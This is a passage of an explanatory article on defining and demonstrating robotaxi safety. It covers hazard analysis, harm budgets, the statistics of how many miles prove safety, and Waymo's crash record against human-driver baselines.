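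The first bad wording relies on the undefined word "unsafely". Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, a guide to hazard analysis, warn against such words because they leave the analyst to work out which condition is dangerous. An engineer could test the second bad wording, but it prohibits only a repeat of one crash. The better wording also covers a cyclist who falls under a car at a junction.

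Both of the better wordings apply regardless of blame. Koopman and Widen imagine a robotaxi fleet that other drivers hit from behind twice as often as they hit human-driven cars, perhaps because the robotaxis brake for no visible reason. If the company counts only crashes that were legally its fault, it will record none of these. They therefore want companies to do better than human drivers on both at-fault crashes and total crashes.

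The choice of exposure measure can change whether the cars appear to do worse in the Tenderloin. The 11 reports from in or near the district make up about 15% of the fire department's 74. If 15% of encounters between robotaxis and emergency vehicles took place there, the cars did no worse there than elsewhere. If only 5% did, they failed there at three times the citywide rate. Incidents per resident would instead measure how much disruption the district bears, which could be high even if the cars drive equally well everywhere.

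A low rate per hour can also look more reassuring than it should. *What is an acceptable risk?* (2025), from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, discusses a target of one death per billion hours for a driver-assistance system. If 100,000 cars each use the system for 1,000 hours, the total is 100 million hours, and the chance of at least one death is about 10%. With a million cars, the expected number of deaths is one. The paper presents a proposal to set targets so strict that a critical event is unlikely in the whole fleet over the product's lifetime. A large robotaxi fleet probably could not meet such a target for every kind of crash, but its developer can state each threshold both as a rate and as the number of events to expect in a year, so that stakeholders see what they are agreeing to.

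### Which constraints have a natural measure

Besides positive risk balance and absence of unreasonable risk, Koopman lists six constraints that any practical definition of acceptable safety should include. Some are much easier to measure than others.

| Constraint | Limit that Koopman proposes | Is there a natural measure? |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive driving | Avoids crashes as well as a competent commercial driver | Partly: the share of avoidable crashes that the car avoids, but someone has to judge which were avoidable |
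| No risk transfer | No substantive increase in risk to an identifiable group of road users | Yes: injuries and deaths by group, though people must choose the groups and define "substantive" |
| Road rules | Follows them except where a reasonable driver would not | Mostly: for example, red lights run per 10,000 red lights met, with a judgement on each excuse |
| Non-negligence | No behaviour that could cost a human driver their licence | No: it depends on a legal judgement about each act |
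| Standards conformance | Follows the industry's safety and security standards | Yes or no for each standard, but this measures the developer's work and not the harm |
| Effect on the transport system | Does not increase harm across all forms of transport | Yes: deaths and injuries per head of population, but one company's share is hard to isolate |

Defensive driving is hard to measure. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that turned across the path of an oncoming car at night. The other car was speeding, and the robotaxi expected it to slow down and turn off, as the road markings required. When it did not, the robotaxi stopped in front of it and they collided. The company argued that the other driver was more at fault. Koopman and Widen reply that the robotaxi could have waited for the car to pass. A developer can replay such conflicts in simulation and compare the robotaxi's driving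 with a model of a good human driver. Waymo has proposed such a model, but Koopman objects that it covers only responses to a conflict that is already visible. A developer using only that model would not measure whether the robotaxi slows down in a chaotic crowd before anyone steps out, as a good driver does.

Non-negligence has no natural measure, but a developer can make much of it testable by agreeing in advance on a list of negligent acts. Running a red light, driving the wrong way or passing a stopped school bus could automatically count as negligent. A reviewer who does not work for the developer could judge acts that are not on the list. The threshold would then be a maximum number of negligent acts per million miles.

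The last constraint in the table is hard to assign to a single developer. A robotaxi company does not control how many people give up the bus, and a limit on harm per head also counts against new trips by people who previously could not travel at all. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that responsibility for enforcing each constraint must go to the parties able to enforce it. On that principle, a city or transport regulator should enforce this one, perhaps by limiting fleet sizes, and the developer should supply the data.

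### Deriving constraints from losses

Developers can use systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), based on the work of the engineer Nancy Leveson, to look for missing constraints before somebody gets hurt. Leveson treats safety as enforcing constraints on how a system behaves, not only preventing parts from breaking. Her approach therefore applies to cases such as a robotaxi that blocks a fire engine while all its parts are working.

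An analyst who uses STPA works down from what people value to what the software may do:

- **Loss:** something that stakeholders find unacceptable. Here, people die because a fire crew arrives late.
- **Hazard:** a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Here, a robotaxi is in the path of an emergency vehicle. The fire is not the hazard, because the developer cannot control it.
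- **System constraint:** the hazard turned round. Robotaxis must stay out of the path of emergency vehicles, and if one gets in the way, someone must detect this and clear it.
- **Unsafe control action:** a command that leads to the hazard in a particular context.
- **Controller constraint:** the unsafe control action turned round, which gives a rule for the software or for a person.

Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways in which a command can be unsafe. The table applies them to the command "stop and stay stopped".

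| What goes wrong | Example | Resulting constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The car does not stop | It enters a junction on green while a fire engine crosses on red | Stop before the junction if a vehicle with a siren is approaching it |
| The car stops when it should not | It halts in the only open lane with an ambulance behind it | Do not stop in an emergency vehicle's path if there is room to pull off |
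| The car stops too early or too late | It stops only after driving through the tape around a fire | Stop before the tape |
| The stop ends too soon or lasts too long | Cruise's car pulled over with a person underneath; another car stays in its lane while a fire engine waits | Stay still while anyone may be under the car; otherwise clear the lane within a set time |

The stop command ended too soon in the Cruise crash and lasted too long when the fire engine was blocked. An analyst who had asked when a stop could end too soon would have had a good chance of finding the failure behind the crash without imagining a pedestrian thrown by another vehicle.

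*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) gives sentence patterns for the last step, such as "shall not provide" a command when some condition holds, or shall provide it within so many seconds of an event. The writer has to name a condition and a time, but the method does not supply the number. In the handbook's main example, an aircraft's automatic brakes must come on within "TBD seconds" of touchdown, so someone still has to determine the figure. STPA also considers the worst case rather than the likely one, so an analyst cannot use it to decide how often a violation is tolerable. Leveson and Thomas describe the four categories as provably complete, but an analyst may still miss some contexts in which a stop could be dangerous.

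### Setting a budget for each kind of harm

The quantitative risk norm supplies the missing numbers. Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, start from the harm that people will tolerate and work back to the vehicle. They divide outcomes into classes by severity, from frightening someone to killing someone, and give each class a maximum frequency. They then sort every possible incident into types, such as "hits a pedestrian or cyclist at under 10 km/h", so that each incident belongs to exactly one type. Each type gets part of the budget. The norm is met if, for every class j,

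f₁ⱼ + f₂ⱼ + … + fₙⱼ < Lⱼ

where fₖⱼ is how often incidents of type k lead to an outcome in class j, and Lⱼ is the limit for that class.

Here is an invented budget for 10 million hours of driving. It assumes that 70% of slow collisions with pedestrians or cyclists cause light injuries and 30% cause serious ones.

| Incident type | Incidents allowed | Light injuries | Serious injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
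| Hits pedestrian or cyclist, under 10 km/h | 50 | 35 | 15 | 0 |
| Hits pedestrian or cyclist, 10 km/h or more | 10 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| All other collisions | 50 | 44 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 110 | 82 | 25 | 3 |
| Limit | | 100 | 20 | 4 |

Light injuries and deaths are within their limits, but serious injuries are not. The developer could cut collisions with pedestrians or cyclists at under 10 km/h from 50 to 30. Those 30 would cause 21 light and 9 serious injuries, bringing total serious injuries to 19, just under the limit. The resulting constraint is that the car has fewer than 30 such collisions in 10 million hours. This constraint already includes a measure, a threshold, an exposure and a definition of a violation.

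The developer can write these constraints without listing every dangerous situation, because any collision, whatever its cause, falls into one of the types. Warg and colleagues see this as the main advantage over ordinary hazard analysis, since a driverless car can meet an almost endless variety of situations. But the deaths would still be within the budget even if all the victims were children, which they recognise people would hardly accept. The developer therefore needs separate limits for vulnerable groups as well as for each severity.

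Warg and colleagues are also wary of rules of behaviour, such as "do not exceed the speed limit", because they think it is hard to show that a set of such rules is complete or that following them will prevent accidents. This is a fair criticism of the rules that Koopman and Widen recommend for fire engines. However, outcomes make poor tests when they are rare or hard to trace. A company would need millions of hours to check the limit on deaths, and it might never learn that a patient died because an ambulance was late. Warg and colleagues expect that it will be harder to define incidents that a car causes among other road users without being involved itself. A developer can sensibly use outcome limits for collisions, and rules of behaviour for harm that the developer is unlikely to see.

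A budget can also determine how a car should drive. In precautionary safety, the car adjusts its driving to what might happen, given how well it can cope. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2022) uses Swedish injury data to limit how often a car may hit pedestrians. An impact at under 10 km/h is allowed at most once in 100,000 hours. The limit becomes ten times stricter with each further 10 km/h, reaching once in a billion hours for impacts above 40 km/h.

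In their example, a dangerous encounter with a pedestrian occurs once every 10,000 hours on a certain kind of urban road. A car travelling at 60 km/h would hit the pedestrian at between 10 and 20 km/h in 5% of those encounters. The average time between such impacts is therefore 10,000 ÷ 0.05 = 200,000 hours, but the required minimum for that impact speed is 1,000,000 hours. The car has to drive more slowly there, or its developer has to improve it until no more than 1% of encounters lead to such an impact.

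### Who sets the thresholds

Engineers cannot derive the limits from either method. European Union rules require the manufacturer to define the acceptance criteria for an automated vehicle. Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Management Core*, write that setting such criteria involves negotiation across society, and leave it out of scope. Warg and colleagues also leave the question open, but expect society and customers to set a political upper limit on risk and the industry's state of the art to show what is achievable. Koopman wants stakeholders to have a say in both the thresholds and the measures, but does not describe how they would reach agreement.

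A manufacturer that sets its own thresholds has an incentive to choose ones it can already meet. It should at least propose them before it sees the test results, and publish its reasons. The people at risk, or their representatives, should be able to object before the thresholds become final.

Many stakeholders have no say in choosing the constraints. Leveson and Thomas define a loss as anything unacceptable to stakeholders, but in practice they expect managers, regulations or customers to specify the losses. Pedestrians therefore have to rely on regulations to cover the dangers they face. The fire department represented people waiting for help fairly effectively because it had staff to record each incident and officials who could complain. Blind pedestrians may face an equally serious problem without any organisation to count their near misses. Constraints based on complaints will therefore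 favour groups with the means to record problems and report them.

Dobbe describes the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud and algorithms that discriminated by ethnicity and income played a central part. Many families fell into debt and lost their homes. Dobbe argues that if the designers had included the effect of a false accusation on a family in their model of the system, they could have written constraints against that harm, including a requirement that families have a proper way to contest the decision.

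Developers can account for some of the people who cannot attend by breaking down incident data by group and asking organisations to represent them. For example, disability groups could represent blind pedestrians, and a public-health body could represent the people who will die in ordinary crashes if a constraint delays a safer fleet. These representatives may misjudge what those people want, so their advice should not be the only evidence.

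### When constraints conflict

Suppose an ambulance comes up behind a robotaxi that has stopped in its lane to avoid a crash. The car may hit something if it moves and will delay the ambulance if it stays. Koopman's principle that a developer may not sacrifice one constraint to improve another does not determine what the car should do at that moment. But most thresholds allow a few violations, so a fleet can still meet both constraints over a year if the conflict is rare enough.

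Developers can often make their cars block emergency vehicles less often without accepting more crashes. If a fleet drives 3 million miles a week and its cars stop in a lane once every 2,000 miles, it makes 1,500 such stops a week. If each stop lasts 10 minutes and an emergency vehicle passes any given spot once every 50 hours on average, the chance that one arrives during a stop is 10 minutes out of 3,000, or 1 in 300. The fleet then blocks about five emergency vehicles a week. If remote staff can clear each stopped car in 2 minutes, the number falls to about one.

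Changing where the cars go may help even more. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) lists three responses to a hazard: accept the risk, change the product's intended use, or add a safety measure. Changing the intended use usually has the greatest effect. For example, a company could keep its cars off the street outside a fire station, or off narrow streets where they can't pull over.

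Some conflicts will remain, and the developer should decide in advance which constraint takes priority. One possible order is:

1. Do not move while a person may be under the car.
2. Do not hit anyone.
3. Clear the path of an emergency vehicle.
4. Follow the ordinary rules of the road.

With this order, a car may cross a solid line to let an ambulance through, but it may not drag an injured pedestrian to do so. Every movement carries some risk of hitting someone, so a car that applied the second rule literally would never make way for an ambulance. The developer therefore has to set a threshold for how small the risk must be before the car moves, perhaps at walking pace. Koopman and Widen add that the analysis of a stop should include what may happen afterwards, such as another vehicle or a train hitting the stationary car, and any delay to emergency crews. A developer who treats stopping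 as free of risk will set the acceptable risk of moving too low.

Koopman and Widen suggest a simple rule for crashes that the car cannot avoid. Once the software predicts that the car will harm someone, it may try to reduce the harm, but it must not choose a path that harms anyone who was not already in danger. A car heading for a tree would not be allowed to swerve into a pedestrian, even to save several passengers. Koopman and Widen concede that this rule may not minimise total harm, but they consider it defensible and fairly easy to build while people disagree about what would be best.

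A developer can also handle such conflicts with budgets, giving each kind of harm its own limit and looking for a way of driving that stays within all of them. In *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems*, Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and colleagues (2026) simulated a car that might hit a jaywalking pedestrian or be struck by the vehicle behind it, and found safety benefits from using limits for several levels of injury. Braking harder helps with the first danger and can worsen the second, but a car that slows down early may not have to brake hard at all.

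If no available design can meet two constraints at once, the stakeholders who asked for them have to change a threshold, narrow the conditions in which the car operates, or wait for a better car. Engineers should not make that choice for them by adjusting a setting in the software.

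## Showing that total harm is no higher than with human drivers

To claim a positive risk balance, a developer needs the rate of harm from its own vehicles, the rate for comparable human drivers, and enough miles to show that the difference isn't due to chance. Developers have more data for this constraint than for any other because police have recorded human crashes for decades. Deaths matter most, but they are so rare that a fleet has to drive hundreds of millions of miles without one before that record is good evidence that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

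### How many miles without a death are enough

Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a death. If deaths happen independently of one another at a constant rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn). The higher the true rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. Statisticians who work at 95% confidence reject any rate that would have given the fleet less than a 5% chance of its clean record. The highest rate they cannot reject is the one for which

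e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n.

A fleet's record of no deaths in 300 million miles therefore supports a claim of at most one death per 100 million miles. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated* (2021) derives the same factor of about three (2.99) for driving measured in kilometres.

At the American rate of one death per 74 million miles, a fleet needs to drive 3 × 74 million = 222 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse than human drivers. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated 275 million miles in 2016 because they used the lower death rate of the time, 1.09 per 100 million miles. The rate is lower still in Britain, where Koopman and Widen give one death per 192 million miles, so a fleet there would need 576 million miles without a death.

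If one death occurs, the factor of 3 rises to 4.7 and the fleet would need to drive 351 million miles. With two deaths, the factor is 6.3 and the distance is 466 million miles. Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers has only a 22% chance of passing the zero-death test, which requires 222 million miles without a death.

### Why a modest improvement takes billions of miles

The zero-death test works only for a fleet lucky or safe enough to have no deaths. A developer who claims that its cars are 20% safer than human drivers expects deaths, and has to show that there are fewer of them than human drivers would have caused. Let H be the number of deaths expected from human drivers over the same miles, and s the improvement (0.2 for 20%). The fleet should then cause (1 − s)H deaths, which is sH fewer. But the count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √((1 − s)H). For 95% confidence,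 the gap has to be about 1.645 standard deviations, which gives

H = 2.7 × (1 − s) / s².

With s = 0.2, H is 54 deaths, which corresponds to about 5 billion miles at the 2016 death rate. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) quotes this figure from the RAND study. At that mileage, a fleet that really is 20% safer has only an even chance of passing, because its death count is as likely to be above the expected number as below it. Raising that chance to 80% takes 11 billion miles.

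Because s is squared, halving the improvement roughly quadruples the miles needed to show it. A fleet would need to drive about 41 billion miles, at today's death rate, to have an 80% chance of showing a 10% improvement, which is the threshold in RAND's early-release policy. At 4 million miles a week, that would take about 200 years. Large improvements take far fewer miles to show. A fleet that is 80% safer than human drivers has an 87% chance of showing within 466 million miles that it is no worse than they are.

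Injuries and crashes are far more common than deaths, so claims about them need fewer miles. *The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (2019) reproduces Kalra and Paddock's results:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if the fleet has no such events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
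| The fleet's rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of showing it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

### An older result about software

In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini in London, concluded that testing cannot practically show that critical software is reliable enough. Aircraft makers want flight-control software to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. By the rule above, showing this by testing takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years on a thousand test rigs. Butler and Finelli also rejected the apparent shortcut of running several separately written programs and multiplying their small chances of failure. Multiplying is correct only if the programs fail independently, and nobody can demonstrate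 that without about as much testing as before.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that someone who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for n hours without failing should give it about an even chance of running for another n hours without failing. A thousand hours without failure therefore justify little confidence that the program will run for the next million without failing.

In December 2025, Koopman called Kalra and Paddock's RAND paper "dated" on a mailing list for safety engineers, because researchers had since found many limits to calculations of this kind. Ladkin (2025) replied in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that neither the question nor the arithmetic was out of date, and regretted that the paper cited neither of the 1993 results. Ladkin concluded that developers could not show their vehicles to be safer in this way in the near future.

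Ladkin is right about the arithmetic, but the conclusion about dates no longer holds. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take more than 12 years to cover 275 million miles. Waymo reached 271.3 million by the end of June 2026 and, at its recent pace, would have passed 275 million about a week later. The billions of miles needed to prove a small improvement are still out of reach. Koopman's objection is more serious than the paper's age because it applies even to a developer that has driven enough miles. The formula assumes that the rate stays constant and that deaths are independent, and a fleet that changes its software and enters new cities may violate both.

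Ladkin also expected Bayesian methods, which combine test results with earlier beliefs, to give similar answers. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) found that they can differ substantially. With some prior confidence in the vehicle and no deaths, the required distance fell from 275 million miles to 69 million. But after 43 deaths, the number consistent with being 20% better than human drivers, the same method required 10 to 20 times as many miles as the others. The reduction in the first case depends on the prior confidence, so a developer who wants to claim it must support that confidence with evidence from design and testing.

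### What the robotaxi record shows

Waymo's figures cover surface streets in five metropolitan areas. Only Waymo can make a strong statistical claim, because its competitors have to report their crashes but not their miles driven, as IIHS points out.

Waymo's vehicles had about 183 injury crashes against an expected 1,024, a reduction of 82%. Considering only chance, the plausible range for that reduction is roughly 79% to 85%. The range for serious-injury crashes is wider, about 85% to 99%, because the fleet had only about three of them.

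The improvement differs greatly between types of injury crash:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Rear-end crashes make up almost half of the total now. Waymo's cars have almost none of the junction crashes that cause most injuries in human-driven cars, but they have much less control over the driver behind.

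*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the full study behind the IIHS announcement, reached a similar result without Waymo's benchmark. The researchers read 736 crash reports from all operators and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159 of them, 64 of which involved Waymo cars with no human driver. Those 64 amount to 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a ratio of 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40).

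Smaller subsets of the same data give little information about relative risk. The 4% higher crash rate in Austin is based on two crashes, which are compatible with anything from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. For cyclists, Teoh and colleagues found a ratio of 1.19 from three crashes, with an interval of 0.38 to 3.69. The 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes that Waymo lists for Atlanta can mislead in the same way. Human drivers would have had only about 1.9 such crashes over the same distance, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none.

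*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) included every operator by comparing types of crashes, which doesn't require mileage data. The study used an AI model to sort 2,450 incidents into federal crash types, and compared those from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police reports. The share of crashes in which one car turned across another's path was less than half that among human drivers, and the share involving a single vehicle was also much lower. This agrees with Waymo's data. But the mix of crash types can't show whether a fleet crashes less, because a fleet could have the same mix and ten times as many crashes.

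#### Fatal crashes

Waymo says it has not driven enough to compare fatal crashes, and it does not publish them as a separate category. Its count of about three crashes with serious injuries or worse would include any deaths, so the number of fatal crashes is probably between zero and three, although Waymo marks some cases as unknown while it waits for police reports.

Teoh and colleagues provide a local baseline. Human drivers in the study's cities were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles off the freeways, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. This counts each vehicle in a crash, which is also how Waymo counts. The national figure of one death per 74 million miles, about 1.35 per 100 million, counts deaths instead and covers every kind of road. The choice between them can decide the result:

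| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper limit, per 100 million miles | Below the national figure (1.35)? | Below the local figure (2.2)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 1.75 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 2.32 | No | No |
| 3 | 2.86 | No | No |

The local figure is the better match, though it weights the cities by human driving rather than Waymo's. Without the count, outsiders can't tell how close Waymo is to a defensible claim about deaths. Koopman wrote in 2026 that no company had enough data for a credible conclusion.

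A developer can also use indirect evidence. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the kinds of fatal crash that happen now, but it can't reveal deaths from errors that only a computer would make, such as Cruise's car pulling over with a person underneath. Predicting deaths from the rate of lesser injuries has a similar weakness, because it assumes that the ratio of lesser injuries to deaths is the same for software and human drivers.

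### Building a fair human baseline

The intervals above allow for chance but not for a badly chosen comparison, which can cause larger errors.

Koopman and Widen report that the death rate per mile on Pennsylvania's most dangerous type of road is about five times that on its safest. A fleet that kept to the safest roads could look several times safer than the state's average driver without driving any better. Waymo therefore leaves freeways out of the human data, as do Teoh and colleagues.

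The human baseline also depends on which parts of a city it covers. Waymo gives more weight to human crashes in the areas where its cars drive most, whereas Teoh and colleagues used whole urban areas, including suburbs. Waymo also increases the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes. The table shows how much of the difference between the two baselines that increase explains, in injury crashes per million miles.

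| City | Teoh and colleagues | The same, plus unreported crashes | Waymo's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, unreported crashes account for almost all of the difference. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still more than three times as high, probably because its cars spend much of their time in dense districts where people crash more often. This would also explain why Teoh and colleagues, who compared cars in the city with drivers across the Bay Area, found a reduction of only 35% in all crashes there. Anyone relying on the San Francisco result should first check how the benchmark is weighted by location.

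**Unreported crashes.** NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, while robotaxi companies have to report even minor ones. Waymo's comparison therefore adjusts the human crash rate upward. Without the adjustment, its 82% reduction in injury crashes becomes 74%. Waymo announced in September 2026 that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury, but 841 is a best estimate rather than a minimum, and without the adjustment it falls to about 510. Teoh and colleagues instead removed robotaxi crashes that people would not have reported. Their method relies on judgement, but it needs no estimate of how many human crashes are missing.

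Robotaxis have modern safety features and are much newer than the average car on the road. Researchers from the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims against Waymo over 25.3 million miles with claims against all human-driven vehicles, and then with claims against only the newest ones. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims and 88% fewer property claims than human-driven vehicles overall, and 90% and 86% fewer than the newest ones, according to the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Newer equipment therefore explains only a small part of Waymo's advantage.

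The average human driver includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Comparing robotaxis with all drivers shows what would happen if they replaced driving as it is now. To judge whether the software drives well, the comparison should be with sober, attentive drivers. If drunk drivers covered 2% of the miles and had 20% of the serious crashes (invented figures), leaving them out would lower the human crash rate by 18%. A fleet that was 20% safer than all drivers would then be only 2% safer than sober ones, but Waymo's 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes would only fall to 94%. Waymo says nobody has good data on how many miles impaired people drive, so a developer who chooses the stricter baseline will have to estimate that mileage.

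About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside. An empty car has no passengers to injure, which lowers the injury rate without any improvement in driving. In Jang's comparison, 28% of automated vehicles' crashes caused an injury, against 66% for human drivers. Counting only occupied vehicles raised the automated vehicles' figure to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is just as large. This is a good defense of its overall record, but a safety case should still report occupied cars separately.

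American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a human baseline of about 2.1 crashes per million miles. Comparing that baseline with a robotaxi fleet's rate, which counts crashed vehicles, would make the fleet look much worse than it is.

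Treating towing as a sign of a serious crash also overstates how serious robotaxi crashes are, because operators tow robotaxis that can't resume driving even when the damage is slight. In Jang's data, only the automated vehicle was towed in 791 crashes and only the other vehicle in 159, although the automated vehicle was usually the one standing still.

Waymo's injury rate is well below the human rate under any of these choices. Even its full rate, 0.67 per million miles, is 55% below the lower human rate of 1.49 from Teoh and colleagues. If a fleet were only 20% safer, its developer could turn failure into success by changing the baseline. The developer should therefore choose the baseline before looking at the results, as with any other threshold.

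The claim is also about total harm, which depends on the number of miles driven as well as the harm per mile. Waymo argues that robotaxis would have to increase total driving by more than 80% to cancel out its safety benefit. This understates its case, because if its cars crash a fifth as often as the cars they replace, they would have to drive five times as many miles to cause the same number of crashes. The margin is much smaller for passengers who would otherwise have taken a train.

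### Counting crashes that were someone else's fault

A developer can make its record look far better by counting only the crashes its cars caused. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was the main contributor in 5 of its 64 crashes, and possibly in another 5. If Waymo counted only those 10, its rate would be 95% below the human rate instead of 68%. But the human rate includes blameless drivers, so the comparison would be unfair unless the analyst removed them too.

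Koopman argues that blame is the wrong measure because a death is the same harm whoever caused the crash. If another driver runs a red light and a robotaxi has time to stop but doesn't, the other driver is at fault, but the robotaxi still failed to prevent the crash. Waymo's published comparisons count crashes regardless of fault, which is the right choice for a claim about total harm.

Fault is also hard to establish from the available records, because the companies write the crash descriptions. Physical data on where the vehicles touched showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other in 26 of the crashes that Jang examined. An AI model working from the companies' descriptions identified only 7 of these, even though Jang had instructed it to consider only the points of contact. Jang therefore relied on the physical data, which show that in the more serious rear-end crashes, automated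 vehicles hit the car in front about once for every eight times that another car hit them from behind. Human drivers as a group hit the car in front as often as they are hit from behind.

That ratio could mean that the vehicles drive well or that they brake so abruptly that others run into them. Crash rates per mile help to distinguish these explanations. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars, although the uncertainty interval just reaches no difference. So there is no sign that abrupt braking by Waymo's cars causes extra crashes or explains their low share of blame.

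A single crash can substantially change the count in a rare category. In November 2026, *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026) reported that two Waymo cars had been in a crash that left one person with life-threatening injuries. If both cars were driving themselves and both were hit, Waymo's method would add two to a category that contained about three in 271.3 million miles, even if another driver was entirely to blame.

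### Risk subsidy

Koopman and Widen use the term "risk subsidy" for a case in which new safety equipment hides the harm done by a driving system. Here is an invented example:

| Vehicle | Driver | Crashes per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Average car on the road | Human | 400 |
| New car with automatic emergency braking | Human | 300 |
| The same new car | Computer | 360 |

The company can truthfully say that its cars crash 10% less often than the average car. But the braking system prevents 100 crashes and the computer driver adds 60, so people who drove the same car themselves would be safer.

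This may already have happened with systems that a human has to supervise. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis by Noah Goodall, which estimated that, after adjustments, early users of one such feature had 11% more crashes with it on than off. The cars were still said to be much safer than the average American car, which usually lacked comparable equipment.

The company in the example meets the net-risk definition if its cars are compared with the average car, but not if they are compared with the same car driven by a human. Both comparisons are legitimate, but they support different claims. The company can truthfully say that replacing today's cars with its own reduces crashes, but not that its computer drives better than people. To support the second claim, a developer has to compare its vehicles with human-driven ones that have similar equipment, on similar roads. Swiss Re's comparison of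 Waymo with the newest vehicles comes close to this, and suggests that better equipment is unlikely to account for much of Waymo's advantage.

### When past miles stop predicting future ones

The safety case has to cover next year's driving, but a crash record comes from places where the company already operates and from software it may have replaced.

*Certified Control* (2021) takes the strictest view of updates, that any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence. Taken literally, this would make a long driving record worthless after every minor fix. But a developer can't just assume that each release is as safe as the last, because that is what it most needs to prove. Waymo pools the data from all its releases, because dividing the miles by release would leave too few crashes in each group, and it approves each new release through a separate process.

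Waymo's fleet may now be large enough to compare a single release with human drivers on some outcomes. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) reports more than 220 million miles by the end of March, so the fleet drove about 50 million in the preceding three months. At that rate, a release that stayed in service for six weeks would cover about 24 million miles, in which human drivers would have about five serious-injury crashes. If the release had none, Waymo could show at 95% confidence that the release was safer than human drivers on that measure. It could not show this for deaths, and it would have the serious-injury result only after the release had been on the road for six weeks.

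New cities cause a similar difficulty. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to cities that Waymo enters later, and Waymo notes that none of the cities in its comparison gets appreciable snow. Insurers often handle thin local data with credibility weighting, which averages the local rate with the rate elsewhere and gives the local rate more weight as local data accumulates. Suppose a fleet has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in its old cities and 3 in its first million miles in a new one. With a weight of 20% on the new city, the estimate is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.67 = 1.14 crashes per million miles. This estimate is sensible if the new city resembles the old ones, but far too low if the new city has, for example, icy hills unlike any the fleet has driven on.

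In November 2026, California ordered Waymo off the state's freeways because of an "imminent hazard", after what the company called "recent freeway construction zone encounters" on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). By the next day, Waymo had suspended driverless freeway rides in every market (Weaver, 2026, *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets*). Nobody could have predicted this from the 271.3-million-mile comparison, because it excludes freeways.

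The nationwide suspension also shows how fleets differ from human drivers. Thousands of robotaxis share the same software, so a mistake by one at a construction site may be repeated by others, whereas one human driver's mistake tells us little about a driver in another state. Koopman and Widen warn that a faulty update, a power cut that darkens traffic lights or an overloaded phone network could cause many severe crashes at once. The 3/n formula would then fail because it assumes that deaths are independent.

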